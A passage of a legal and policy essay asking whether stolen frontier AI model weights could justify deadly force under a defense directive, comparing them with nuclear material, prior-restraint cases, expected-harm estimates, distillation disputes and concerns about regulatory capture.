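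Criminal penalties are easier to justify. Stealing trade secrets and breaking into computers are already crimes, and lawmakers could add a heavier sentence for someone who takes dangerous weights knowing that they will help with an attack. The history of laws on bomb-making instructions supports requiring that knowledge. In 1995 Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to distribute any such instructions on the internet, but the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. A court can also examine the model and the thief's intentions afterward, with much more evidence than a guard would have. Penalties would probably do little to deter a foreign intelligence service, though.

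Deadly force is the hardest measure to justify by comparing weights to nuclear material. Even if the law treated weights exactly like civilian nuclear material, an AI company's guards could not shoot a fleeing thief merely to protect them, because guards at nuclear plants may not do so merely to protect plutonium. The comparison matters more at military sites, where the directive applies, but differences between weights and nuclear material seriously weaken the case for shooting there. The thief may have already sent a copy elsewhere, a freely available model may be nearly as good, and the thief may lack the other things an attack requires. The comparison shows that a theft might contribute to mass death, but not that stopping a particular thief would prevent it.

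## How certain would the danger have to be?

Nobody can prove in advance that a stolen model would kill anyone, but most rules on dangerous things require less certainty than proof, and how much less varies with the rule. A developer may encrypt its weights merely because it cannot rule out a danger, whereas a US court will rarely stop a newspaper from printing something unless the harm is nearly certain. The definition of inherently dangerous property is closer to the court's standard.

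### Five standards

The table lists the standards from weakest to strongest, but the order is approximate because some concern how sure the decision-maker must be and others concern how close or severe the harm must be.

| Standard | Where it applies | What it permits | Do frontier weights meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cannot rule out" | Developers' safety policies | Extra security and limits on the developer's own model | Yes, for several models |
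| "Unacceptable risk" | Export control | A license requirement | The Commerce Department decided that two models did, then lifted the controls after 18 days |
| More likely than not | Most civil lawsuits | Damages and other civil remedies | No, if the question is whether a given theft would lead to a death |
| "Would create an imminent threat" | Directive 5210.56 | Deadly force against theft | Not on the public evidence |
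| "Direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage | Court orders against publication | Stopping a publication in advance | No |

A developer that "cannot rule out" a danger lacks the evidence to exclude it, and the danger itself could be slight or serious. If a model fails a dangerous task in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/20)) at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Further failures would lower that upper limit, even though the model would be the same.

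Such a weak standard suits precautions that a developer can undo. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company's policy allowed it to apply a higher standard of protection to Claude Opus 4 without being sure the model needed it. If further tests showed that the model was below the threshold, the company could remove or adjust the protections. Anthropic later judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but still kept biological safeguards in place for the public version. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes extra warning levels for such uncertain cases, based on which bottlenecks a model removes.

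Whether a risk is "unacceptable" depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability, and an official sets the limit. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The Commerce Department reevaluated "diversion risks" before it eased the controls two weeks later, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Without a stated probability or limit, an outsider cannot tell whether the risk had fallen or officials had become more willing to accept it.

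"More likely than not" is the only one of the five standards with a number, just over 50 percent. It is a poor guide to rare disasters because it doesn't account for how severe the harm would be. A 60 percent chance of a broken arm would meet the standard, while a 40 percent chance of an epidemic would not.

### What "imminent" could mean for weights

The directive requires that possession of the item "would create an imminent threat" of death or serious bodily harm. It must be close to certain that possession would create this threat, but not that anyone would die. Ammunition is on the directive's list, for example, even though someone who steals a case of it may well sell it without anyone getting hurt.

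"Imminent" could mean that the harm would come soon, although the Department of Defense ties the word more to circumstances than to a fixed period. It could also mean that the holder needs little more than a decision to cause the harm. Explosives meet that test. Weights come closer to meeting it for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, but in both cases the thief still needs more than the file.

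A third possibility is that a threat is imminent when the guard has the last good chance to prevent it. This reading is the most helpful for anyone who wants to classify weights as inherently dangerous, since nobody can recall a copy once it is out. The list includes special nuclear materials, which gives this reading some support, because a thief with enriched uranium still has a lot of work to do but police may never find the metal again. However, a guard has the last good chance to stop almost any theft. This reading would also make a list of informants inherently dangerous, since its theft might lead to deaths months later.

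The most natural reading of "imminent" is readiness, since the department's own phrase is "ready to happen". Enriched uranium fits that reading badly, but the department's examples cover it by including special nuclear materials. The department could add model weights to the examples, which would be easier to defend than leaving a commander to interpret "imminent" broadly enough to cover them.

### Why stopping a publication takes the most proof

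In 1971 the US government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US decisions on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court (1971) refused to block publication. Its short unsigned opinion held that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it is published.

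The opinion did not define that burden. The best-known wording comes from Justice Potter Stewart, who could not say that disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) attributes the phrase to the whole Court, but it comes from a separate opinion that only Justice Byron White joined. Justice William Brennan, who was at least as strict, objected that the government had argued only that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm. He would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea.

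White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he still voted against the government. He added that he would have no difficulty upholding criminal convictions on facts too weak to justify a prior restraint. The strict standard for blocking publication therefore does not necessarily protect people from punishment afterward.

Eight years later, in the hydrogen bomb case *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin found that the government had met Stewart's test. Warren said Howard Morland's article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need a large, sophisticated industry and imaginative scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized nation avoid blind alleys and build a bomb sooner. In AI policy, this would be called uplift to a well-resourced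 group. "Surely" and "immediate" don't describe such a harm well, so Warren applied the test more loosely than Stewart had worded it.

Warren's main reason was a "disparity of risk". Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically prohibited disclosing such data. The government had no comparable statute to support it in 1971.

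Other newspapers published the information soon after the order, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. No higher court decided whether Warren was right.

These cases concern people who want to publish something. A guard who stops a thief from taking model weights is protecting the owner's control of them, and freedom of speech gives nobody a right to take them. Stewart's test could become relevant if the thief gave the weights to a website and the government asked a court to stop the site from posting them, or if the government forbade a developer to release its own model.

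### Are weights speech?

Stewart's test would apply to weights only if publishing them counts as speech, which the Supreme Court has never decided. The leading case on software began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program and the State Department refused permission. Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that an appeals court protected the program's source code because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other. The court expressly left out object code, the version a computer runs. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, but other courts still follow much of the reasoning.

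Rozenshtein compares weights to object code. Weights are lists of billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot read, and their main use is to make a computer do something. He accepts some exceptions. For example, a ban on distributing weights might violate users' rights if it left them unable to use a model at all, although most people use models over the internet and never need the weights themselves. Mark and Scher, who favor restricting dangerous models, also doubt that the First Amendment protects weights, but they expect it to protect the training algorithms that developers write.

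The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that represented Bernstein, takes a broader view. It argued after the June 2026 letter that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption software. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a model's outputs are protected speech. Both arguments are stronger for using a model than for possessing its weights, since a person can read a model's answers without having the file. An open-weight developer has a better claim to distribute the file than a user or a thief does, because it is sharing its own work.

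Even if weights are speech, the government might not always need near certainty of danger to restrict their release. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licensing system more leniently than an outright ban, provided the system has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government has to justify each refusal. They also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways to resolve conflicts. The government did not have to prove that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States.

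### The item and the thief

Officials can take months to study whether a kind of item is dangerous, but a guard would have only seconds to judge whether a particular thief will use it to hurt someone. The directive requires probable cause to believe that the target poses a threat when guards defend themselves or others, but only an "actual theft" or sabotage when they protect inherently dangerous property, because the commander has already judged the item to be dangerous.

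The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, does the same for nuclear material. Federal regulations allow its guards to use deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to prevent the theft of special nuclear material. The guards must know or reasonably believe that the site or shipment contains at least a Category II quantity, the second-highest tier, and all lesser means must have failed or be impractical. But they do not have to determine the thief's purpose, because the department considers every such theft "to pose a significant threat of death or serious bodily harm".

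For the same reason, these guards may shoot to catch a fleeing nuclear thief. The directive's rule on fleeing suspects is narrower, requiring probable cause to believe that the person has committed an offense that involved or threatened serious injury or death, and that the escape would endanger people nearby.

Private guards, who may shoot only to defend people, have to judge the threat themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Use of Deadly Force by Licensee Guards to Prevent Theft* (1988), a letter to companies with formula quantities of nuclear material, includes members of the public among the people guards may defend. Its five examples all involve a violent assault, visibly armed intruders or people placing explosives. None involves an employee quietly walking out with plutonium. The letter does not present the examples as a complete list, so a guard could argue that such a theft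 immediately threatens the public.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exercise of arrest authority* allows guards at the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil, to use deadly force only to protect people from an imminent threat. They may not use it just to stop a theft of oil, even though the country might badly need the oil.

Deciding in advance that plutonium is dangerous is defensible for three reasons. Hardly anyone would steal it for a harmless purpose, the danger barely changes over decades, and a guard who recovers all of it has kept it from being used. Those reasons are much weaker for model weights. A thief might want to sell them, copy a rival's work or spy. The release of a comparable open-weight model may remove the added danger within months, and recovering a stolen copy may not prevent its use because another may already be outside the building.

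Guards would also have trouble recognizing weights. A detector at the gate can pick up plutonium's radiation, but a drive holding a frontier model looks like any other drive. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people carry storage devices out of a site 100,000 times a year, that an alarm wrongly flags one exit in 1,000, and that someone steals the weights once every ten years. Guards would face 100 false alarms a year, or about 1,000 for every real theft, so an alarm would be a good reason to search someone but a very poor reason to shoot them.

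A decision in advance would be easier to defend if officials had compared the particular model with the best open-weight one, confirmed that a thief could read the file, and reviewed the decision often. The guard would still not know the thief's purpose, and the danger depends on that purpose much more with weights than with plutonium.

### Estimating the added harm

One way to combine these uncertainties is to estimate the expected marginal harm of a theft, meaning the number of deaths it would add on average:

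expected extra deaths = chance that the thief attempts mass harm × (chance of success with the stolen model − chance of success with the best open-weight model) × deaths if the attempt succeeds

Suppose the thief has a 1 percent chance of attempting an attack. The attack would have a 2 percent chance of success with the stolen model and 1.5 percent with a free one, and would kill 100,000 people if it succeeded. The theft then adds 0.01 × (0.020 − 0.015) × 100,000 = 5 expected deaths. These figures and the others in the table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

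| Case | Calculation | Expected extra deaths | Chance that the theft adds a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.01 × (0.020 − 0.015) × 100,000 | 5 | 1 in 20,000 |
| An open-weight model catches up | 0.01 × (0.020 − 0.020) × 100,000 | 0 | None |
| The thief is less likely to attempt an attack | 0.001 × (0.020 − 0.015) × 100,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 200,000 |
| The stolen model helps much more | 0.01 × (0.100 − 0.015) × 100,000 | 85 | About 1 in 1,200 |
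| A successful attack kills a million people | 0.01 × (0.020 − 0.015) × 1,000,000 | 50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| The thief's group is already planning an attack | 0.5 × (0.020 − 0.015) × 100,000 | 250 | 1 in 400 |
| The attack is on hospital computers | 0.05 × (0.50 − 0.30) × 20 | 0.2 | 1 in 100 |

In the starting case, the theft would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of adding 100,000 deaths and would otherwise add none, for an average of five. US regulators generally value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. Even at $10 million, preventing this theft would be worth $50 million for the lives alone, and $850 million if the stolen model helped much more. That could justify a good deal of encryption, staff screening and physical security.

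But a 1 in 20,000 chance falls far short of "would create an imminent threat". Even if the thief's group is already planning an attack, the theft adds only a 1 in 400 chance of success, and most of the danger comes from the group. The hospital case has the highest chance of an added attack in the table but the fewest expected deaths of any case except the one with none. A rule based on expected deaths would therefore prioritize unlikely catastrophes, while a rule based on imminence would prioritize smaller, more likely attacks.

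The formula assumes that a thief is as likely to attempt an attack with a free model as with a stolen one. If the stolen model raised the chance of an attempt from 1 to 1.2 percent, the result in the starting case would be (0.012 × 0.020 − 0.010 × 0.015) × 100,000 = 9 deaths. The formula also counts only one group of attackers, so the total would be higher if the thief sold copies to several.

### The precautionary argument

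Someone who favors caution could argue from these numbers that waiting for near certainty leads to more deaths. If many thefts each add five expected deaths, a government that ignores them because each attack is unlikely will eventually let a great many people die. Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous, because the first clear proof that a stolen model can cause mass death might come only after it has done so.

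The argument can even seem to support shooting. If stopping the thief in the starting case has a 56 percent chance of keeping the weights secret, as in an earlier example, stopping the theft would save 2.8 lives on average (5 × 0.56), and one thief would die.

This calculation is weak because it depends on guesses. If the thief is ten times less likely to attempt an attack, stopping the theft saves only 0.28 lives on average, and the shooting takes more lives than it saves. Nobody has the data to estimate that chance to within a factor of ten. Large death tolls make the problem worse. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth comes to eight expected deaths. Anyone can imagine a chance that small, so a rule that let guards kill on that basis would hardly limit them.

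Defenders of precaution can reply that ignoring a small probability is also a guess, in effect that the probability is zero. Governments do prepare for unlikely disasters, for example by building dams to withstand floods they expect less than once in a thousand years. This is a good argument against doing nothing about stolen weights. But dam builders have records of past floods, and if they are too cautious, they mostly waste concrete.

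A shooting will almost certainly kill one person, while the deaths it might prevent are only possible. A thief who knowingly takes weights for a terrorist group arguably bears much of the responsibility for being shot. A blackmailed employee, or a courier who doesn't know what is on the drive, bears less, and a guard may be unable to tell which of these people is taking the weights.

The disparity of risk that persuaded the Wisconsin district court is also much smaller for deadly force. Warren reasoned that society can overthrow a dictator, repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error, and that correction is impossible only when human life is at stake. A court can lift an order against a magazine, and the Commerce Department did lift its controls on Anthropic's models. Nobody can reverse a shooting, so both possible mistakes are permanent. They still differ in scale, but that difference depends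 on the same uncertain numbers. The precautionary argument is therefore convincing for measures that would at worst waste money, but much weaker for deadly force.

### Should certainty rise with the severity of the power?

The law as a whole doesn't follow the natural principle that the more severe a power is, the more certain the danger should be before anyone may use it. Developers' precautions and export licenses do fit that principle fairly well. But a guard may kill in self-defense on probable cause, which courts do not treat as requiring a probability above 50 percent, while a judge needs near certainty of grave harm even to delay a newspaper article, and a jury needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict a thief.

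The certainty the law requires also depends on how much time there is, what the person has done and how easily officials could abuse the power. A guard facing an armed attacker has no time to gather evidence, and the attacker's own behavior creates the danger. A criminal court judges something that has already happened, so it can take the time to be sure. Judges distrust prior restraints partly because governments want to hide their embarrassments, as Justice William Douglas stressed in the Pentagon Papers case.

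For model weights, these considerations mostly favor a high standard of certainty. A guard may have only a split second to decide, but the commander who classified the model had weeks or months to examine the evidence. An unarmed thief who has threatened nobody has also done much less than an attacker to justify a guard's fear.

Requiring near certainty of death would still be too strict. Nobody can be nearly certain that a stolen vial of anthrax would kill anyone, but the directive covers dangerous pathogens. It would be more reasonable to require strong evidence of what the item can do, even if the thief's plans are unknown. Anthrax meets that requirement, since letters containing the spores killed five people in the United States in 2001. For weights, the most useful evidence would be a controlled trial in which people with the frontier model usually completed a harmless stand-in for a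 deadly project, while similar people with the best open-weight model usually failed. No published trial has made that comparison.

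## Could the label be stretched to protect commercial value?

Most of the evidence on what a stolen model could do belongs to the company that built it. That company would also benefit if the government guarded the weights, because they are both the possible hazard and its most valuable asset. An official who protects the weights to save lives also protects the company's lead over its competitors.

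For now, a commander could stretch "inherently dangerous property" only at a site that Directive 5210.56 covers. But the directive may eventually cover the government's planned AI computing facilities, which would presumably hold companies' models. Lawmakers could also use the label to protect private data centers.

### Who holds the evidence

In autumn 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with its researchers. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

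Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked for the full report. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's UK business, refused on December 4, writing that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the refusal reinforced concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

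White's two reasons are hard to separate. If faster AI progress is dangerous, keeping research methods from rivals is a safety measure. But any company would also do this to keep its lead, and an outsider who sees only the redacted version can't tell which reason mattered more. Some assessments lose less to redaction. When METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it found that, apart from exceptions it noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

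Anthropic's public account of its research speed erred toward understatement, although one might expect a company seeking public protection to exaggerate its model's danger. Its August risk report said the speed-up had "not yet" reached a factor of two, the level in the company's threshold for automated research. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported METR's view that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might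 already have crossed the early warning threshold.

METR measured the pace of research, not what a thief could do with a file, so its findings are little evidence of whether weights endanger anyone. They do show that a commander who relied on a company's public report could be misled. To work out what a theft would add, the commander would need the same kinds of internal records, which the company could often refuse to provide. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

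### How the label could spread

The easiest way to stretch the label would be to apply it to every valuable model at a site. Labeling everything in the server room would be much simpler for a commander than comparing each new version with the best open-weight model. The health department made a similar choice for convenience when it kept the bacteria that make botulinum toxin in Tier 1.

The label could also spread from weights to knowledge. Anthropic withheld evidence from the public because it might help other developers move faster. If helping other developers were enough to make information dangerous, the label could cover training code, research notes and even safety test results, although none of them can hurt anyone directly.

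The directive's phrase "unauthorized individual" is equally broad. It covers a foreign spy who takes the weights, but also an engineer who takes them to a rival company, an employee who leaks them to prove that the developer lied about its tests, and a journalist who accepts them from that employee. These people pose very different levels of danger to life. A rival would probably use the weights to improve its products, and a journalist would have little reason to run the model at all. A leaker could still cause harm by giving the weights to somebody careless, but most leakers need only documents to make their case.

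Protesters are less likely to take anything, but the directive also permits deadly force against sabotage. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee. They splashed blood and painted slogans on a building that held highly enriched uranium. The guard who found them did not shoot. A jury convicted them of sabotage, but in 2015 a federal appeals court threw out those convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the three intended to interfere with national defense. The guard's restraint is reassuring, but the case shows that "sabotage" can be stretched even at a site where the danger is real, and an appeal could not have reversed a shooting.

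### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers, is the clearest current case of commercial and security claims being mixed. The copier never has access to the original weights. Suppose a company buys five billion tokens of answers at $25 per million. The answers cost $125,000, while a set of frontier weights can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The copier still has to pay for its own chips and staff, and its model will be an imitation, but the savings can be large.

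On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly used a gray market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and shared bulk-bought subscriptions among teams of developers. China's embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the year, according to TechRadar.

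The White House had made the same complaint in an April memo. Lokmat Times quotes the memo's warning that distilled models may lack the original's safeguards. That warning is the part of the government's case that bears most directly on safety.

| Claim | Who bears the loss | Does it concern a threat to life? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying shortens development and cuts its cost | US developers | No |
| The copiers break terms of use and regional restrictions | US developers | No |
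| Copying threatens US technological leadership | US developers and the country | Not by itself |
| Copies may lack safeguards | Anyone whom a user of the copy might harm | Yes, if the copy can give dangerous help |

The abilities that the agencies say DeepSeek copied are mostly commercial, such as legal work, question answering and creative writing. Software engineering, which they say Moonshot copied, is closer to hacking. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. For Moonshot they list GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gave away under a license that lets anyone build on it. These problems suggest that the agencies were not very careful to separate harmful copying from copying in general, but they do not refute the main accusation, which rests on far more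 than these two lists.

Moonshot's case is the best support for the security claim. According to the agencies, the company used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the free model that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. If distillation contributed much to that ability, copying by query has already had a more lasting effect than many thefts would, but nobody has shown publicly how much it contributed. Fable 5 also had safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, so Moonshot may have learned general programming from it more than methods of attack.

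The developers' complaint about distillation makes it harder to call the weights inherently dangerous. The better distillation works, the less a thief gains by stealing the original, because a close copy is already available. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, argued in April that the copies' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, the original weights remain more dangerous than the copies, but the copying is also less alarming.

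The language of theft now extends beyond the legal definition. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) uses it in its title, and Just Security quotes the cybersecurity executive Dmitri Alperovitch on "theft via distillation". But Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that distillation is "not inherently nefarious". Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and academics routinely distill companies' models for research. Distillation also does not fit the directive's idea of taking property, because a customer who asks a model questions removes nothing from the building and there is nobody for a guard to stop.

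Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential* also groups weight theft with distillation. It proposes a single security duty that would require developers to protect their weights and to have channels for reporting distillation attacks to a government agency. Reporting is a mild measure and could give the agency useful information. The grouping would become a problem if lawmakers later attached stronger powers to the whole duty, because powers meant for weight theft would then also apply to breaches of terms of use.

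### Secrecy that protected something else

Officials have often used security rules for purposes other than security. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying it would reveal military secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report. The government declassified the report in the 1990s. It described maintenance failures but contained very little about the equipment. The families then alleged fraud, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2005, partly because details that look harmless now might have helped an enemy at the time. The secrecy kept evidence of the Air Force's negligence from the people suing it, though the case doesn't prove that anyone lied.

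Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's side in the Pentagon Papers case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the papers' publication. He thought officials who classified documents were mostly worried about embarrassment. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information prohibited classifying anything to prevent embarrassment or to "restrain competition". The directive's definition of inherently dangerous property includes no such prohibition, probably because nobody would try to restrain competition by calling grenades dangerous.

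Those cases mostly protected officials. For companies, the closer precedent is the Economic Espionage Act, which Congress passed in 1996 largely out of concern about foreign spies. One of its two main offenses requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents. The other covers ordinary theft of trade secrets, and prosecutors have used it far more often. Information counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Frontier weights easily meet that test, whether or not they could hurt anyone.

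The case of Sergey Aleynikov shows how prosecutors can present a commercial secret as dangerous. Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, copied code for the bank's high-speed trading system before leaving for a new company. After the FBI arrested him in 2009, a prosecutor told the court that someone who knew how to use the program could manipulate markets with it. A jury convicted Aleynikov, and he spent about a year in prison before an appeals court reversed the convictions in 2012. The court held that the code was not "goods" under a law on stolen property, and that the trade secrets offense did not then cover a program the bank never meant to sell. Congress amended the offense within the year to cover such programs.

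Congress had a fair reason to do so, since a secret can be worth stealing even if the owner never sells it. But the law went from targeting foreign spies to being used against a bank's former programmer, and critics fear the same kind of expansion for AI. The act at least provides for a trial and an appeal, and it does not treat every trade secret as a threat to life.

Nuclear secrecy has hurt private companies as well as helped them. In 1969 KMS Industries, a company in Michigan, hired the physicist Keith Brueckner to develop a way to compress and ignite fusion fuel with lasers. Brueckner had been a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and controlled nuclear technology. The commission treated the work as restricted data because compressing fusion fuel has much in common with the design of a hydrogen bomb. It stopped the company for a time, then in 1971 let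 it continue under secrecy rules and at its own expense. In 1974 the company's subsidiary KMS Fusion used lasers to compress a pellet of fuel until it released neutrons from fusion, before the government's own laboratories did.

The commission had a real security concern, but it was also judging the work of a competitor to its laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos. A government that runs its own AI projects, or prefers one supplier, could have a similar conflict of interest over a private developer's weights. Besides keeping rivals away from a company's technology, the label could stop the company from using it.

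### A label turned against Anthropic

Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Afterward, on February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government had mainly reserved that label for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries, and the law behind it concerns the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a military system. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

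Before the designation, officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its models on the department's terms. Amodei objected that the two threats were contradictory, since one treated the company as a security risk and the other its model as essential to national security. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

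The supply-chain label concerns who may sell to the government, so it did not authorize anyone to shoot. Still, it is good evidence that officials may apply a security label during a contract dispute. The export letter to Anthropic four months later had a separate trigger, but it also went much further than the regulation it cited. A company that asked the government to declare its weights inherently dangerous would give officials another label to use against it.

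### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a powerful company shapes rules to protect itself instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, similarly argues that stricter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

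24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports a more specific objection from Sacks a year later, to a draft bill he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, and Sacks expected it to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, a model with 300 billion weights trained on six trillion tokens would cross it (6 × 3 × 10¹¹ × 6 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵). As chips improve, more companies will be able to afford such a run, so the objection has some force unless the threshold rises or the bill also exempts small companies.

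Anthropic responds that its proposals slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones. A post on the company's behalf, archived by The Code, points out that SB 53 and an earlier California bill, SB 1047, completely exempted companies below a certain size. Lawfare describes Amodei as repeatedly arguing for fewer hurdles for companies that are not at the frontier. The post adds that fair institutions can spread power instead of concentrating it, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do.

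The exemptions answer the charge about startups fairly well, but they do less for a large open-weight developer. A rule that classified frontier weights as too dangerous for outsiders to possess would leave Anthropic's business largely intact, because its customers never receive the weights. The same rule would end the business model of a company that publishes its weights and remove the free alternatives that limit what closed developers can charge.

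The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposals, finding that they specify preemption, under which federal rules would override state ones, far more fully than they define thresholds or the methods of measuring them. A company that wants relief from state laws would naturally start with preemption, although defining a threshold is also much harder than drafting a preemption clause.

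*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants liability for defective products, not a system of government approval, to discipline AI companies. He told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, describes him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered policy to the industry's benefit. Neither the AI companies' interests nor Sacks's settle who is right about the danger, because either side could profit from a claim that is true.

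### Three replies to the fear

The government, not the company, would make the designation. That is an important safeguard, and the events of February and June 2026 show that officials do not simply do what Anthropic wants. But officials who lack independent tests have to rely on the developer's evidence. The agencies' references to technological leadership also show that the government has an interest in American companies staying ahead, so on some questions officials and the company would want the same thing.

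A second reply is that no company would seek the label just for profit, because security costs money. That depends on who pays. A developer bears the cost if the law makes it build vaults and screen its staff, but if soldiers guard the site, taxpayers bear much of the cost and the developer keeps the benefit. Even if companies must pay for the security themselves, the requirement can help the largest of them. A $150 million security system would take 1.5 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but 30 percent at one with $500 million.

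A finding of danger can also hurt sales, as it did when Anthropic had to switch off two models in June. This is the most persuasive reply, because the risk of losing sales gives companies a reason to resist the label. But the finding does not always keep a model off the market. OpenAI still released Astra to the public after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. A company may be happy for officials to call its weights dangerous as long as it can keep selling access to them.

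### Signs that a designation protects revenue

Outsiders, or at least a court or a congressional committee, could see some features of a designation, even though nobody can observe an official's motives directly.

| What to check | Suggests that it protects lives | Suggests that it protects revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The stated harm | A named way in which people could die | Development costs, market share or a lead over China |
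| The models covered | Only those with a tested dangerous ability | Every unreleased or valuable model |
| The comparison | The best open-weight model at the time | An old baseline, or none |
| The evidence | Officials outside the company have seen all of it | The company has withheld the parts that could help rivals |
| The acts covered | Taking a usable copy of the weights | Distillation, hiring a rival's staff or leaking documents |
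| The developer's own conduct | It limits dangerous uses for paying customers too | It sells the same dangerous help to anyone who pays |
| After a free model catches up | Officials withdraw or review the label | The label stays |

One of these signs alone would prove little. A company might have a good reason to withhold evidence, and a label might last because of a slow bureaucracy. The most informative sign is probably what happens after a free model catches up, because safety and commercial interest then lead to different decisions. Guarding the older weights saves few if any lives by then, but the company may still want to keep them from competitors who could study how it built them.

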